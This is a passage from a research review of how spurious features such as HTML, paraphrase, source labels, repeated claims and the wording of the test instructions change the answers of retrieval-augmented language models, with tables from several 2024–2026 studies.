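| Llama-3.1-8B, Bing documents | 87.5% | 93.5% | 93.0% | 90.8% | 97.0% |

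Style edits again changed correctness most often, in about one case in eight. The other families caused fewer changes than on Wikipedia. Paraphrases improved most clearly, with the share of cases in which Mistral's correctness stayed the same rising from about 87% to 94%. A longer document may state the answer several times, so an awkward edit to one sentence matters less. Trivia questions may also be easier for these models to answer from memory. The experiment changed the questions, the search engine and the document length all at once, so we can't tell which of these made the difference.

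Each family contains only a few hundred pairs. The style family has 200, so its score is uncertain by about four or five points in either direction. The published scores are only robustness rates, without win and lose rates, so readers can't tell whether the edits made the answers better or worse.

### Evidence from newer models

All eight models in these tests date from 2024, although the paper appeared in July 2026. Paired tests like these on readers released in 2026 are hard to find.

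The nearest equivalent is *When Knowledge Changes* (2026). Kim, Pasini and Tonella tested GPT-5-mini, a model from August 2025, on four sets of questions about financial documents and on RepLiQA, whose documents describe invented people and places. They kept only questions that the model consistently got wrong without documents and right with them, over ten trials. They sampled 300 questions from each set, gave the model only the best-matching piece of text for each question, and checked whether its answer stayed the same after an edit.

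Many of their edits add sentences, which makes them closer to explicit noise, but two change only the form of the retrieved text. Adding typing errors to 1% of characters caused 1.9% to 9.7% of answers to fail, depending on the dataset. Splitting the text in two caused 2.0% to 9.0% to fail. Adding a statement that contradicted the right answer had a much larger effect, causing violations of the expected behaviour in 18.0% to 27.0% of cases.

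Every answer in this experiment started out right, so no edit could correct a wrong one. GPT-5-mini's rates for edits of form can therefore be compared with the share of Mistral's right answers that became wrong, which was 8.2% with paraphrases and 13.1% with HTML. GPT-5-mini's rates are similar or somewhat lower. The edits, questions and scoring were all different, so the comparison can't be used to measure how much newer models have improved.

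The rates are also suspiciously uniform. On ConvFinQA, a financial dataset, typing errors, fragments of code, garbled sentences and off-topic sentences each broke 4.3% of answers. Such different edits are unlikely to be equally harmful, so a small group of fragile questions, or variation between runs, may account for much of the total. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure every source of randomness.

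They also edited documents before indexing. Splitting text into smaller pieces before indexing broke more answers than splitting the retrieved text on four of the five datasets, and it broke up to 14.7% of answers on one of them. In one case, they moved the chunk boundaries in a story about a runner named Emily. The system had correctly answered that a sprained ankle was the obstacle in her marathon training, but after the change it retrieved a different fragment and answered that she had struggled to balance running with a full-time job. SURE would miss an error like this because it edits text only after retrieval.

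The study tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, only as a possible fix. It answered correctly in 263 of the 807 cases where an edit to the retrieved text had made GPT-5-mini fail. As with SIG_Wiki, these cases were another model's failures, so they can't be used to estimate how often GPT-5.4 changes its answers in general. Roughly 350 of the 807 cases involved contradictory statements, which are a content problem.

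Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, also compared answers across formats, but for files that users upload. They gave identical content in four file formats to four document-processing systems, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and the decision differed between formats in 41.33% of instances. In their opening example, a system running a 2024 version of GPT-4o had to decide which of two patients needed care first. It noted a leg fracture and correctly gave both equal priority when the records were in a plain text file, but favoured one patient based on their jobs when the same records were in a CSV table.

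That 41% isn't directly comparable to SURE's 13%. Comparing four versions of a file gives more chances for disagreement than comparing two, and the provider's own software converts an uploaded file before the model receives it. The decisions also sometimes changed when the researchers repeated the same run.

Other 2026 studies report only total accuracy for each format. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on facts about 8,780 invented star systems, guilds and creatures. It presented the same facts as Markdown, plain text, prose or a table. The models recalled them almost perfectly in every format until the text reached about 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. In longer texts, accuracy differed between formats by as much as 48 percentage points for one model, and no format was consistently best.

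If a model's accuracy is near-perfect with both formats, few of its answers can change between them, because at least one of any two differing answers must be wrong. For example, if a model scores 98% with each format, at most 4% of its answers can differ in correctness. So these models seem quite robust to format when texts are short and state facts plainly. A 100-word Wikipedia passage is far shorter than the length at which they began to fail, although real prose can be much harder to read than a list of made-up attributes.

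Total scores are less informative on harder tasks. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) compared HTML with Markdown for tables in documents that AI agents had to search. HTML gave better results for seven of 11 agents, which could easily be due to chance. HTML was the most harmful format for the two small readers in SURE, but tags that mark a table's rows and columns carry information that tags around a paragraph don't.

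*Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* (2026) found no significant overall difference between four formats. GPT-5.2 scored 84% with YAML and 85% with JSON. If it attempted the same tasks in both formats, it could have been right in one and wrong in the other on anywhere from 1% to 31% of them.

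## Experiments with several passages

SURE pairs each question with one passage, but most systems put several in the prompt. A second passage can make up for a first one that is hard to read, because it may state the answer more plainly. It can also contradict the first, and then the reader has to choose between them.

### Five Wikipedia pages in fourteen forms

Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*, kept the retrieved pages fixed and changed only their form. They took their questions from KILT-NQ, a version of Natural Questions that records which Wikipedia page each answer comes from, and kept 2,391 after dropping those with missing or unreliable annotations. For each question they took the five best-matching pages. If none of the five was a recorded answer page, they put one in fifth place, as happened for 39%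 of the questions. The results therefore describe how a reader performs when the pages it receives include a recorded answer page.

The readers received the pages either unchanged or after one of thirteen transformations. Some kept a selection of the original words or sentences, some summarised the pages, and some restated everything as paraphrases or as lists of single facts, called propositions. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B each produced a set of the summaries, paraphrases and lists. Another model, Qwen 2.5 32B, judged the answers, so a correct answer in unexpected wording could still count.

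A transformation can lose the answer as well as change the form. To measure this, Ross and colleagues introduced answer retention:

retention(T) = (1/N) Σ 1[T(dᵢ) still supports aᵢ]

Here T is the transformation, dᵢ is the answer page for question i, aᵢ is the question's known answer, and the bracket is 1 if the judge finds that the transformed page still supports the answer. Suppose a program cuts the Millennium Falcon page to 100 words around the sentence that shares the most keywords with the question. That sentence may mention the ship and Han Solo but not Lando Calrissian, and the page then no longer retains its answer.

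The table shows ten of the fourteen forms. All figures are percentages, and length is relative to the original pages.

| Form of the pages | Length | Retention | Qwen 3.5 9B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral-Nemo 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pages (closed-book) | – | – | 40.0 | 45.5 | 51.7 | 47.5 |
| Original | 100 | 98.6 | 81.3 | 80.6 | 80.0 | 73.9 |
| Paraphrase by Llama | 105.3 | 99.2 | 81.2 | 80.7 | 79.8 | 74.8 |
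| Propositions by Gemma | 119.0 | 98.8 | 81.1 | 80.0 | 80.3 | 73.6 |
| Propositions by Llama | 121.2 | 98.6 | 79.8 | 80.0 | 80.1 | 72.4 |
| About half the tokens deleted (LLMLingua2) | 47.0 | 98.5 | 79.0 | 76.4 | 77.6 | 76.5 |
| Section summaries by Gemma | 43.5 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 79.1 | 78.7 | 77.9 |
| Section summaries by Llama | 28.1 | 94.4 | 76.8 | 76.8 | 70.6 | 76.5 |
| Summary for the question by Llama | 1.7 | 95.2 | 80.8 | 78.3 | 80.7 | 75.5 |
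| Snippet chosen by a cross-encoder | 3.5 | 74.3 | 68.3 | 67.5 | 67.1 | 67.8 |
| Snippet chosen by BM25 | 3.6 | 52.8 | 60.7 | 58.3 | 58.9 | 60.3 |

Rewording every paragraph left Qwen's accuracy almost unchanged, and turning prose into lists lowered it by at most 1.5 points. Accuracy was much worse with the snippets. They are about as short as the summaries written for the question, but the snippet programs scored each sentence separately. A large language model wrote the summaries after reading the whole page.

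A rough calculation shows how much of this retention can explain. Let r be the retention rate, a the reader's accuracy when the answer survives, and m its accuracy from memory. If nothing else mattered, then

accuracy = r · a + (1 − r) · m

For Qwen, m is 40.0%, and its score on the original pages implies that a is about 82%. The formula then predicts 62% for the BM25 snippets and 71% for the cross-encoder snippets, close to the actual 60.7% and 68.3%. It leaves out some important factors, such as the chance that one of the other four pages contains the answer, and that text without the answer can make a reader less likely to answer from memory. Still, lost answers seem to account for most of the drop in score.

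The formula predicts a score of about 79% for Llama 3.1 8B on the section summaries by Llama, but the reader scored 70.6%. The same reader scored 80.7% with the summaries written for the question, which retained almost the same share of answers. Gemma also lost 4.2 points when LLMLingua2 deleted about half the tokens, although retention hardly changed. Ross and colleagues conclude that wording, structure and length have limited effect when retention is high. This fits the results for the paraphrases and lists, but form can still change a particular reader's score by several points.

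### What the other pages cost

Ross and colleagues also gave each reader the answer page alone, and then five copies of it. Qwen scored 87.6% with one copy, 87.7% with five, and 81.3% with the answer page and four other pages. Llama scored 84.0%, 84.4% and 80.0% on the same three inputs. For these two readers, the content of the other pages lowered the scores, not the length of the prompt, unless repeating the answer helped about as much as the extra length hurt.

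Mistral-Nemo, by contrast, scored 84.8% with one copy, 80.8% with five and 73.9% with the mixed set. Gemma's section summaries raised that last figure to 77.9%, although they lost a few answers. Ross and colleagues leave the cause open. These results suggest difficulty with long prompts, but Gemma's paraphrases also raised accuracy, to 77.0%, despite being slightly longer than the originals, and the shortest summaries produced no significant gain.

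All four readers are small, and the same judge measured both retention and accuracy. If that judge tends to miss answers in lists, it could lower both scores and make them look more closely connected than they are. The scores are also totals, which can stay level while individual answers change. This is one reason the study seems to contradict SURE.

### Whether to keep the HTML

Ross and colleagues did not test HTML, and researchers disagree about whether to give it to readers. *HtmlRAG* (Tan, Dou and colleagues, 2024) argued for keeping HTML because it preserves structure that plain text loses.

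*PixelRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a loss. The question was who received an honorable mention for the 1996 Morgan Prize, a mathematics award for students. The plain-text passage contained the right name, Lenhard Ng, but the parser had flattened a list grouped by year into a series of lines starting with dashes. The reader answered "Kiran Kedlaya", who had received the honorable mention a year earlier.

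Their own solution is to show the reader a screenshot of the page. For comparison, they also retrieved three plain-text passages for each question and gave a small reader the matching HTML from the original web pages. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, accuracy was 59.8% with HTML and 71.6% with plain text. On multiple-choice questions about news photographs, it was 56.6% with HTML and 59.0% with plain text. The retrieved articles were nearly identical in both conditions, so the difference arose at the reading stage.

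The size of the gap is somewhat uncertain. The plain-text scores come from the reader Qwen3.5-4B, but according to an appendix, an older model, Qwen3-VL-4B, read the HTML. With that older model, plain text scored 69.0% and 55.9%. If the appendix is right, HTML lowered the score by about nine points on SimpleQA and did not lower it on the news questions.

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the tags dilute the evidence. On SimpleQA, HTML made the retrieved text 3.8 times as long, increasing the average from 7,601 to 28,941 characters. But this comparison changes length and format together, and they report no test that separates the two, such as adding meaningless filler to the plain text until it is as long as the HTML. The HTML may also have contained more of the article, because their program returned whole page elements, such as a complete table, when a passage matched only part of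 one.

Other experiments help separate the effect of length from that of tags. Putting five copies of a Wikipedia page in the prompt made it long but didn't lower Qwen's or Llama's accuracy, so length isn't always harmful. In SURE, HTML tags lowered both small readers' accuracy while barely lengthening the prompt, so tags alone seem able to hurt a small reader. It is still unknown how much of the loss in *PixelRAG* comes from length, because repeated evidence and thousands of characters of markup may affect a reader differently.

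Wang and colleagues also built a system that both searched and read raw HTML. Its accuracy on Natural Questions was 26.5%, against 55.9% for plain text and 30.4% for the same reader with no documents. Its retriever found the right article slightly more often than the plain-text retriever did, but this measure counts any passage from the right article, even one without the answer. The HTML collection had 25.7 million passages and the plain-text collection 15.7 million, so a typical HTML passage probably covered less of its article. Three such passages could easily have missed the answer, so the drop in accuracy can't all be attributed to the reader's difficulty with tags.

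The evidence favours clean text over raw HTML when a small model reads ordinary prose, but it doesn't rule out keeping selected tags, such as those that mark table rows. Lost structure seems to cause a minority of reading errors. The reader had the necessary evidence in only 8.2% of the plain-text system's failures on SimpleQA. In another 36.6%, none of the top 100 text passages contained the answer, which Wang and colleagues attribute to parsing. Keeping the structure may therefore matter more for what gets into the collection than for how the reader handles it.

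Markup can also carry extra data. Volpini, Raad and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Linked Data as a Memory Layer for Agent-Orchestrated Retrieval*, added JSON-LD, a block of labelled facts, to the HTML of company web pages. The average accuracy score rose from 3.62 to 3.89 on a five-point scale, a gain of 0.27, although they report it as 0.17. The reference answers came from the same structured data, which favours the version with the block. They didn't test plain text, so the result is little help in deciding whether to keep HTML.

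### Why disagreement makes form matter more

A preference for one form or source has little to act on when every passage supports the same answer. A toy model makes this clearer. Let the probability that a reader chooses answer A over answer B be

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(c + f)])

where c is how strongly the content of the passages favours A, and f is a push from their form or labels. Set f to 0.5. If the content is evenly balanced (c = 0), the push raises the probability of A from 50% to 62%. If the content strongly favours A (c = 4), the same push raises it from 98.2% to 98.9%. Experiments with evenly matched passages are therefore good at revealing a preference, but they show it where it has the most influence.

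Wan and colleagues' 2024 experiment with opposing web paragraphs was an early test of this sort, but it compared the texts themselves and did not determine whether the publisher's name matters.

Schuster designed an experiment around that question. Each of its 7,440 conflict pairs consists of two tables about the same fictional person, building or other subject, identical except for one value, such as a date of birth. Both tables use Markdown, so writing style can't favour either one. The 13 open-weight models had to choose between the two values, first with no sources named and then with an invented source above each table. The preference for a source is the change in probability:

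preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

If a model assigns a date a probability of 55% before it is attributed to a government registry and 70% afterwards, the preference is 15 percentage points (invented figures). Schuster ran every pair in both orders because models also favour particular positions.

All 13 models preferred a value with a named source to one without, and 11 of them ranked both governments and newspapers above both individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Adding the option "Can't be answered" left the ranking the same for 11 models. That option was arguably the right choice when no sources were named, since nothing distinguished the two tables. Yet OLMo-2 7B gave it an average probability of only 0.2%, and the highest figure for any model was 59.4%, for Qwen2.5 32B.

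When Schuster asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, their answers significantly contradicted these choices in 38 of 195 comparisons. Asking a model which sources are credible may therefore mislead a developer about how it will answer.

### A bad source with no competitor

Models are better at preferring the better of two sources than at rejecting a bad one when it is the only relevant source. For *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) generated documents about fictional agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction, and labelled each with a web address. In one task, the model got one untrustworthy document and 15 irrelevant ones, with a prompt to ignore unreliable sources and say "I don't know" if necessary. Every model failed more than 35% of the time, and most repeated the untrustworthy claim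 in nearly every case.

The models did much better when a reliable document gave a competing answer. A source label can evidently influence which of two answers a model chooses, yet fail to make it reject the only answer available. That may be one reason Wikipedia and Twitter links changed few answers in SURE.

Ahdritz and Kleiman's documents differed in style as well as address, so the models could have recognised fan fiction from style alone. Most models did worse on pairs of real news articles, whose styles were more alike. This is consistent with style having helped, although the real articles differed in other ways too. Models that reasoned at length before answering did better, but the strongest of those tested, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025.

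### Labels for human and machine authors

A label can also change which document a reader cites while hardly affecting its answer. In a chapter of *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, Abolghasemi (2026) gave three models ten documents per question, only one of which contained the answer, and asked for a short answer with citations. In one setup, a person had written that document and Llama 3 had rewritten the nine others. The models saw the documents with no author labels, with true labels ("Human" or "LLM"), or with the labels swapped.

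The table gives results for 500 questions from Natural Questions. Citation precision is the percentage of cited documents that were correct.

| Reader | Precision: no labels | Precision: true labels | Precision: swapped labels | Correct answers, same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 51.0 | 53.4 | 44.0 | 77.6%, 77.4%, 77.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 53.5 | 59.9 | 44.8 | 76.6%, 79.0%, 76.2% |
| GPT-4 | 64.1 | 66.1 | 60.3 | 76.0%, 77.6%, 75.8% |

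All three models cited the right document more reliably when it was labeled as human-written, even if Llama 3 had written it. Abolghasemi reports that author labels changed citation quality by 3 to 18% across both datasets. By contrast, answer correctness varied by less than three points on Natural Questions.

In this setup, the answer document was always the only one of the ten with its label. A unique label could attract attention regardless of its content, which makes the comparison with unlabelled documents hard to interpret. The comparison between true and swapped labels is more reliable because the answer document stands out equally in both.

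Here too, the change in the average understates the effect on individual questions. When the answer document was model-written, true labels lowered GPT-4's precision by 3.6 points, from 63.3 to 59.7. The average absolute change on individual questions was 9.7 points, because the labels improved the citations for some questions and worsened them for others.

### Repeating one claim

In real search results, several pages often repeat one original claim. Schuster tested what happens when a government table competes with two matching social media tables that give a different value. The second social media table moved probability towards the social media value by 33.9 points on average and reversed the models' usual preference for the government.

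This could be a reasonable response to a majority, since two sources are usually better evidence than one. To check, Schuster attributed both copies to the same account, so the second copy added no new source. The shift was still 30.0 points. In a third version, a single table named two accounts as its sources, and the shift was only 6.2 points. The models responded mostly to the number of copies and very little to the number of sources.

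Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, looked for the same effect in real web text. The dataset has 1,635 disputed yes/no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable, and 15,058 documents found through Google. For 200 randomly chosen questions, Naphade recorded the model's answer without documents, then added opposing documents one at a time. These were different web documents in one condition and paraphrases of a single document in the other.

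| Reader | Answers flipped: different documents | Answers flipped: paraphrases | Documents needed: different | Documents needed: paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

For every model, paraphrases eventually flipped more answers than different documents did. Different documents flipped more when the prompt contained only one or two, and fewer of them were needed to flip an answer. The last two columns are averages over only the answers that flipped, so they leave out the most resistant cases.

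Naphade compares this to the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe a statement more after hearing it again. Two other explanations are possible. First, a question has on average fewer than five documents on either side, whereas a language model can produce any number of paraphrases. Unless Naphade limited the paraphrases to match, the paraphrase condition had more chances to flip an answer. Second, a model wrote all the paraphrases and may have made the argument clearer than the original web page did. Schuster's exact copies avoid this second problem, so the two studies together support a repetition effect more strongly than Naphade's alone.

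The effect weakened when the prompt already contained one document on each side. Models then needed more evidence to change their answers, and for Llama-3.1-70B, different documents regained some of their advantage over paraphrases. Smaller models sometimes still responded more to paraphrases. Llama-3.1-70B was also 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer if the document supporting that answer came first. A retriever's biases can therefore affect the answer even when the prompt includes documents on both sides.

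Gemini flipped 21.5% of its answers when given all the documents, the highest rate of the four models, but its changes towards "yes" and towards "no" almost exactly cancelled out. Its mean probability of answering "yes" was 0.640 without documents and 0.641 with all of them.

The models were also poor at predicting their own behaviour. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document's removal would change its answer most, then removed each document to check. The model was right for 26% of questions. With about nine documents per question, guessing would be right roughly 11% of the time.

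### Whether readers prefer model-written text

Findings conflict on whether readers prefer model-generated passages to retrieved ones. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave readers a retrieved passage and a model-generated one that contradicted it, and found that the readers systematically favoured the generated text, even when it was wrong. In a 2025 study of factual questions, Chen and colleagues found that this preference disappeared and that a passage's accuracy determined the answer, regardless of its source.

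A passage that a model generates in response to a question will probably address it directly, while a retrieved web page may mention the answer in the middle of something else. Since readers favour relevant text, an apparent preference for machine writing could be a preference for text that answers the question directly. Rewriting an existing passage gives a better test, because the rewrite starts from the same information.

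Such tests find little sign of a preference. Ross and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B scored 79.8% on both the larger Llama model's paraphrases and Gemma's. Gemma 3 12B scored slightly higher on Llama's paraphrases than on its own family's, 80.7% against 79.4%. However, the experiment rewrote all five pages in the same way, so a model-written page never competed with a human one. The results show that readers can use both kinds of text equally well, but not which kind a reader would follow if the two disagreed.

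Abolghasemi's test with unlabelled documents comes closer to a competition, because human and model-written texts appeared in the same prompt. When the answer document was a rewrite and the nine others were human-written, all three readers' accuracy was 2.4 to 5.4 points lower than when a person had written the answer document. If the readers favoured machine writing, their accuracy should have been higher. Some of the difference may be chance, and a rewrite can lose the exact answer string that the scoring requires. The nine other documents didn't contain the answer, so the competition was for the reader's attention, not between two contradictory claims.

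Model-written text could gain influence even if readers have no preference for it. A language model can turn one page into many paraphrases at almost no cost, and dense retrievers often rank them above the original. If the prompt includes several of these paraphrases, the reader receives one claim repeated in different words, the condition that flipped the most answers in Naphade's experiment.

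## How the question-answering test shapes the results

In 2024, Cuconasu and colleagues reported that a reader sometimes answers better when its prompt contains random Wikipedia passages as well as the passage with the answer, with gains of up to about 35%. Two years later, Mazuryk and colleagues reproduced this "power of noise" with the original settings. When they changed the instruction and let the readers write longer answers, most of the benefit disappeared, even though the passages were of the same kind.

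This matters for spurious features because SURE uses nearly the same instruction, the same scoring rule and questions from the same dataset. Some of the changes it records may come from how a reader handles the test rather than how it reads the passage.

### Random passages that seemed to help

Mazuryk and colleagues first repeated the experiment with two of its small models from 2023, Llama-2-7B-Chat and MPT-7B, with each parameter compressed to four bits. In the arrangement that showed the benefit, the prompt contained the instruction, the random passages, the gold passage and the question, in that order. They used the instruction with the five-token limit and the "NO-RES" option, and the software stopped every response after 15 tokens.

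In the reproduction, Llama 2 answered 56.5% of questions correctly from the gold passage alone. Adding one random passage lowered this to 48.8%, but accuracy gradually rose as more were added, reaching 58.7% with 14, only about two points above the starting score. MPT gained more, rising from 18.1% to 26.8% with six random passages. The position of the gold passage mattered far more than the addition of random passages. With 14 random passages, Llama 2 scored 58.7% when the gold passage came just before the question, 35.5% when it came first and 33.7% when it was in the middle.

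Random passages helped most when the other passages in the prompt came from a retriever and might not contain the answer. Adding 15 random passages to four retrieved by BM25 raised Llama 2's accuracy from 20.6% to 29.5%.

Mazuryk and colleagues then used uncompressed models and changed the settings in steps. One change was to add a chat template, the markers that show a chat model where the user's message begins and ends. The original experiment had used raw text without one. The table shows percent accuracy with the gold passage alone and with 14 random passages in front of it. Each row includes the changes from the rows above.

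| Settings | Llama 2: gold only | Llama 2: plus 14 random | Llama 3: gold only | Llama 3: plus 14 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.9 | 61.0 | 14.6 | 67.9 |
| Chat template | 9.1 | 22.9 | 67.5 | 35.2 |
| 100 output tokens | 54.7 | 68.9 | 77.7 | 80.8 |
| Reworded instruction | 81.3 | 78.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |

Under the original settings, when Llama 3 was given only the gold passage, nearly three quarters of its outputs were blanks to fill in, such as a row of underscores followed by "(extract max 5 tokens)". Asked for the number of death row inmates in the US, it produced a blank and a request to extract the answer, although the passage gave the figure as 2,718. Adding random passages seems to improve its score by 53 points, but that gain is measured against these mostly blank outputs.

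The chat template eliminated most of the blank responses, but the models now began with a polite sentence, and the 15-token limit cut them off before they reached the answer. One response to "Where does the mora last name come from?" starts by citing a document as the source of the answer and ends partway through the document's title.

Raising the limit to 100 tokens fixed much of this, but adding random passages still helped. Llama 2 now gained 14 points with 14 random passages and 18 points with 12, far more than in the original experiment. With the gold passage alone, 51.7% of its wrong responses contained "NO-RES". The gain disappeared only when the researchers reworded the instruction to drop both the five-token limit and the option to refuse.

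Three other readers, Mistral, Falcon3 and Qwen2.5, never showed the effect under the original settings, where adding 14 random passages lowered their scores by 2.6 to 7.3 points. With the reworded instruction, all five readers scored between 81% and 87% with the gold passage alone, and adding 14 random passages lowered their scores by at most 2.6 points.

A second rewording asked for a short answer and allowed the reply "Unsure about answer". Every reader scored lower with it than with the first rewording, and Qwen2.5 gained 2.2 points from random passages. This suggests that readers refuse too often when allowed to, but asking for a short answer could also have lowered the scores.

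Mazuryk and colleagues conclude that the test handicapped readers that received only the gold passage, because they were more likely to refuse or get cut off. That fits Llama 3's blank responses but not every row of the table. When Llama 2 had the chat template but only 15 tokens, cut-off responses made up 53.6% of its errors with the gold passage alone and 68.8% with 14 random passages. Cut-off responses rose from about 49% to 53% of all responses, yet accuracy also rose, so some other kind of error must have become much rarer.

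Their test of compression is also less clear than they suggest. They write that the effect persists in uncompressed models, and for MPT it does. For uncompressed Llama 2, two of their tables give 60.9% with the gold passage alone, but with 14 random passages one gives 53.6% and the other 61.0%. Neither table shows a real gain, and the difference between them is larger than the gain for compressed Llama 2.

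The tests with a chat template or new instructions also leave out MPT, which gained more than Llama 2 in the reproduction, and the experiment that added random passages to retrieved ones. There is good evidence that random passages don't generally help a chat model that already has the gold passage, but they might still help in a prompt full of imperfect search results.

### When a changed answer is a refusal

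The instruction changed scores much more than most edits to a passage do. With the gold passage alone, Qwen2.5's score rose from 59.6% under the original settings to 87.1% after all the changes. The instruction also changed which reader scored higher, with Mistral beating Qwen2.5 by 16 points under the original settings and losing to it by just over one under the new ones.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) took SURE's instruction, with slight modifications, from the same experiment by Cuconasu and colleagues, as they explain in an earlier version of the SURE paper, *Quantifying the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features*. The instruction keeps the five-token limit and the NO-RES option, and the scoring treats a refusal as a wrong answer. If a reader answers "Lando Calrissian" with Markdown but "NO-RES" with HTML, SURE records the same loss as if the reader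 had answered "Han Solo" with HTML.

Accuracy on passages without the answer, called noise passages, may help show whether an edit makes a reader more cautious. Correct answers from these passages must come mostly from memory, so more caution should lower accuracy there too. The table shows the change in accuracy on known questions, in percentage points, after each format edit.

| Edit | Mistral: golden | Mistral: noise | Llama: golden | Llama: noise |
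|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | −5.6 | −4.2 | −8.2 | −2.3 |
| JSON | −4.5 | −3.0 | −2.3 | −0.7 |
| YAML | −0.4 | −1.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Markdown | −0.5 | −0.2 | +3.1 | +1.9 |

The edits rank in nearly the same order for both kinds of passage. HTML, for instance, lowered Mistral's accuracy on noise passages from 10.98% to 6.83%, which fits the earlier suggestion that HTML makes the readers refuse more often. JSON may do the same, and Markdown may make Llama refuse less, but these are only inferences from accuracy. The markup could instead lower accuracy by leading a reader to copy something irrelevant, and the title that comes with each format could raise it by helping the reader recall an answer.

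If refusals are the cause, lower accuracy reflects mistaken refusals only when the document contains the answer. When the document lacks the answer, a reader that stops answering from memory is following its instruction more closely.

The robustness rate also misses some changes that a user would notice. An edit that turns a false answer into "NO-RES" counts as no change because both responses are scored as wrong, even though the user would much rather see the refusal.

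### Which passages count, and how many

SURE calls a passage golden if it contains an accepted answer string, a definition that causes more trouble when the reader can refuse to answer by responding NO-RES. For example, the passage about Alabama's food tax contains the string "seven" but doesn't give the number of districts. A reader that follows the instruction and refuses is marked wrong, while a careless reader that answers "seven" is marked right. An edit that made the reader more careful would therefore count as a loss.

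This should lower accuracy on golden passages, and a rough comparison supports that. Across known and unknown questions combined, Mistral answered about 66% of cases correctly from SURE's golden passages before any format edit. With nearly the same instruction, Mazuryk and colleagues measured 75.9% for Mistral on gold passages chosen by human annotators. The two tests used slightly different versions of Mistral and different question samples, though SURE's sample had the advantage that Mistral already knew the answers to half of its questions.

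A test that gives the reader model one passage at a time may exaggerate the effect of an awkward paraphrase, because the model can't find the answer in another passage. It may also understate the effect of a publisher's name, because the model has no other source to compare it with.

The instruction also affects how much extra passages lower a reader's accuracy. Fourteen random passages lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy by 7.3 points under the original settings and by 0.2 points after the changes. A researcher who used only the first figure would recommend very short prompts.

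### String matching and model judges

String matching can mark correct answers wrong and wrong answers correct. For "Who is the yellow rose of Texas named after?", the accepted answer is "Emily D. West". The gold passage also gives her name as Emily Morgan, and one reader replied "Emily Morgan", followed by "NO-RES". The scoring marks this wrong, though a person might accept the name. If an edit to the passage made a reader switch from one name to the other, SURE would count a change in correctness, even though either name would answer the person's question.

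Longer responses cause the opposite error. A reader allowed 100 tokens could copy most of a 100-word passage and pass, because the copy would contain the accepted string. Some of the improvement that came with the longer limit may reflect this easier test. The list of accepted answers is also incomplete. Ross and colleagues dropped 359 of 2,837 questions because no annotated page contained a listed answer or because the list lacked correct answers.

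Yang and colleagues checked their scoring by having Llama-3.1-70B reason step by step and then judge the answers to the questions paired with Bing documents. The table compares robustness rates under both methods.

| | Style | Paraphrase | Sentence order | Format | Metadata |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, string matching | 88.0% | 94.0% | 94.5% | 94.0% | 99.0% |
| Mistral, judge | 90.5% | 91.5% | 92.0% | 93.8% | 96.0% |
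| Llama, string matching | 87.5% | 93.5% | 93.0% | 90.8% | 97.0% |
| Llama, judge | 85.0% | 92.0% | 91.0% | 90.8% | 93.3% |

They describe the results as similar, which is fair for the robustness rates. But the judge found more changes in eight of the ten comparisons, and the difference looks larger as a rate of change. For Mistral, that rate rises from 5.5% to 8.0% with sentence order and from 1% to 4% with metadata.

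The extra changes might be mistakes by the judge. Suppose the correctness of an answer never changes, but the judge gets each verdict wrong with probability e. It will report a change with probability

2e(1 − e)

An error rate of 1.5% produces false changes in about 3% of pairs, enough to explain the whole metadata gap for Mistral. The samples are also small, so the 2.5-point gap for sentence order represents fewer than ten pairs.

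The two methods could also have reached similar totals by finding changes in different pairs. If string matching flagged 5.5% of pairs and the judge flagged a different 8%, the robustness rates would be the same as they are now. Comparing the verdicts pair by pair would show whether the methods flagged the same ones.

The judge also isn't independent of the rest of the experiment, because Llama models rewrote the passages, checked that the meaning had survived and judged the answers. One of the two readers was also a Llama model. If these models all miss the same kind of lost detail, the meaning check won't catch the loss and the judge may not either. Using a judge from another model family and having a person read a sample of the disagreements would be a stronger check.

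### Variation between runs

A reader can give different answers to identical prompts, because it samples its tokens. The temperature T controls how much. If the model gives token i a probability of pᵢ, sampling at temperature T uses

pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

SURE uses a temperature of 0.1, which raises each token's probability to the tenth power before rescaling. If the two most likely tokens start at 0.60 and 0.30, the model samples the first about 999 times in 1,000. If they start at 0.50 and 0.45, it samples the first only 74% of the time, and two runs of the same prompt would differ at that token about 38% of the time.

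The low temperature keeps most answers stable between runs, but not those where the model's top choices are nearly tied. A small edit is also most likely to change these answers, so it is hard to tell whether a change came from the edit or from random sampling. Running every unedited prompt twice would measure the effect of sampling directly, but Yang and colleagues report no such run.

Their results still allow a rough upper limit on how often chance alone changes correctness. Adding a date to an HTML page changed correctness in about 5% of Mistral's known, golden pairs and 4% of Llama's. Repeating the same prompt would probably change correctness no more often than that. HTML changed it in 13% of Mistral's pairs and 15.5% of Llama's, so most of its effect must be real. The effect of the date might be entirely chance, especially as it fixed and broke nearly equal numbers of answers.

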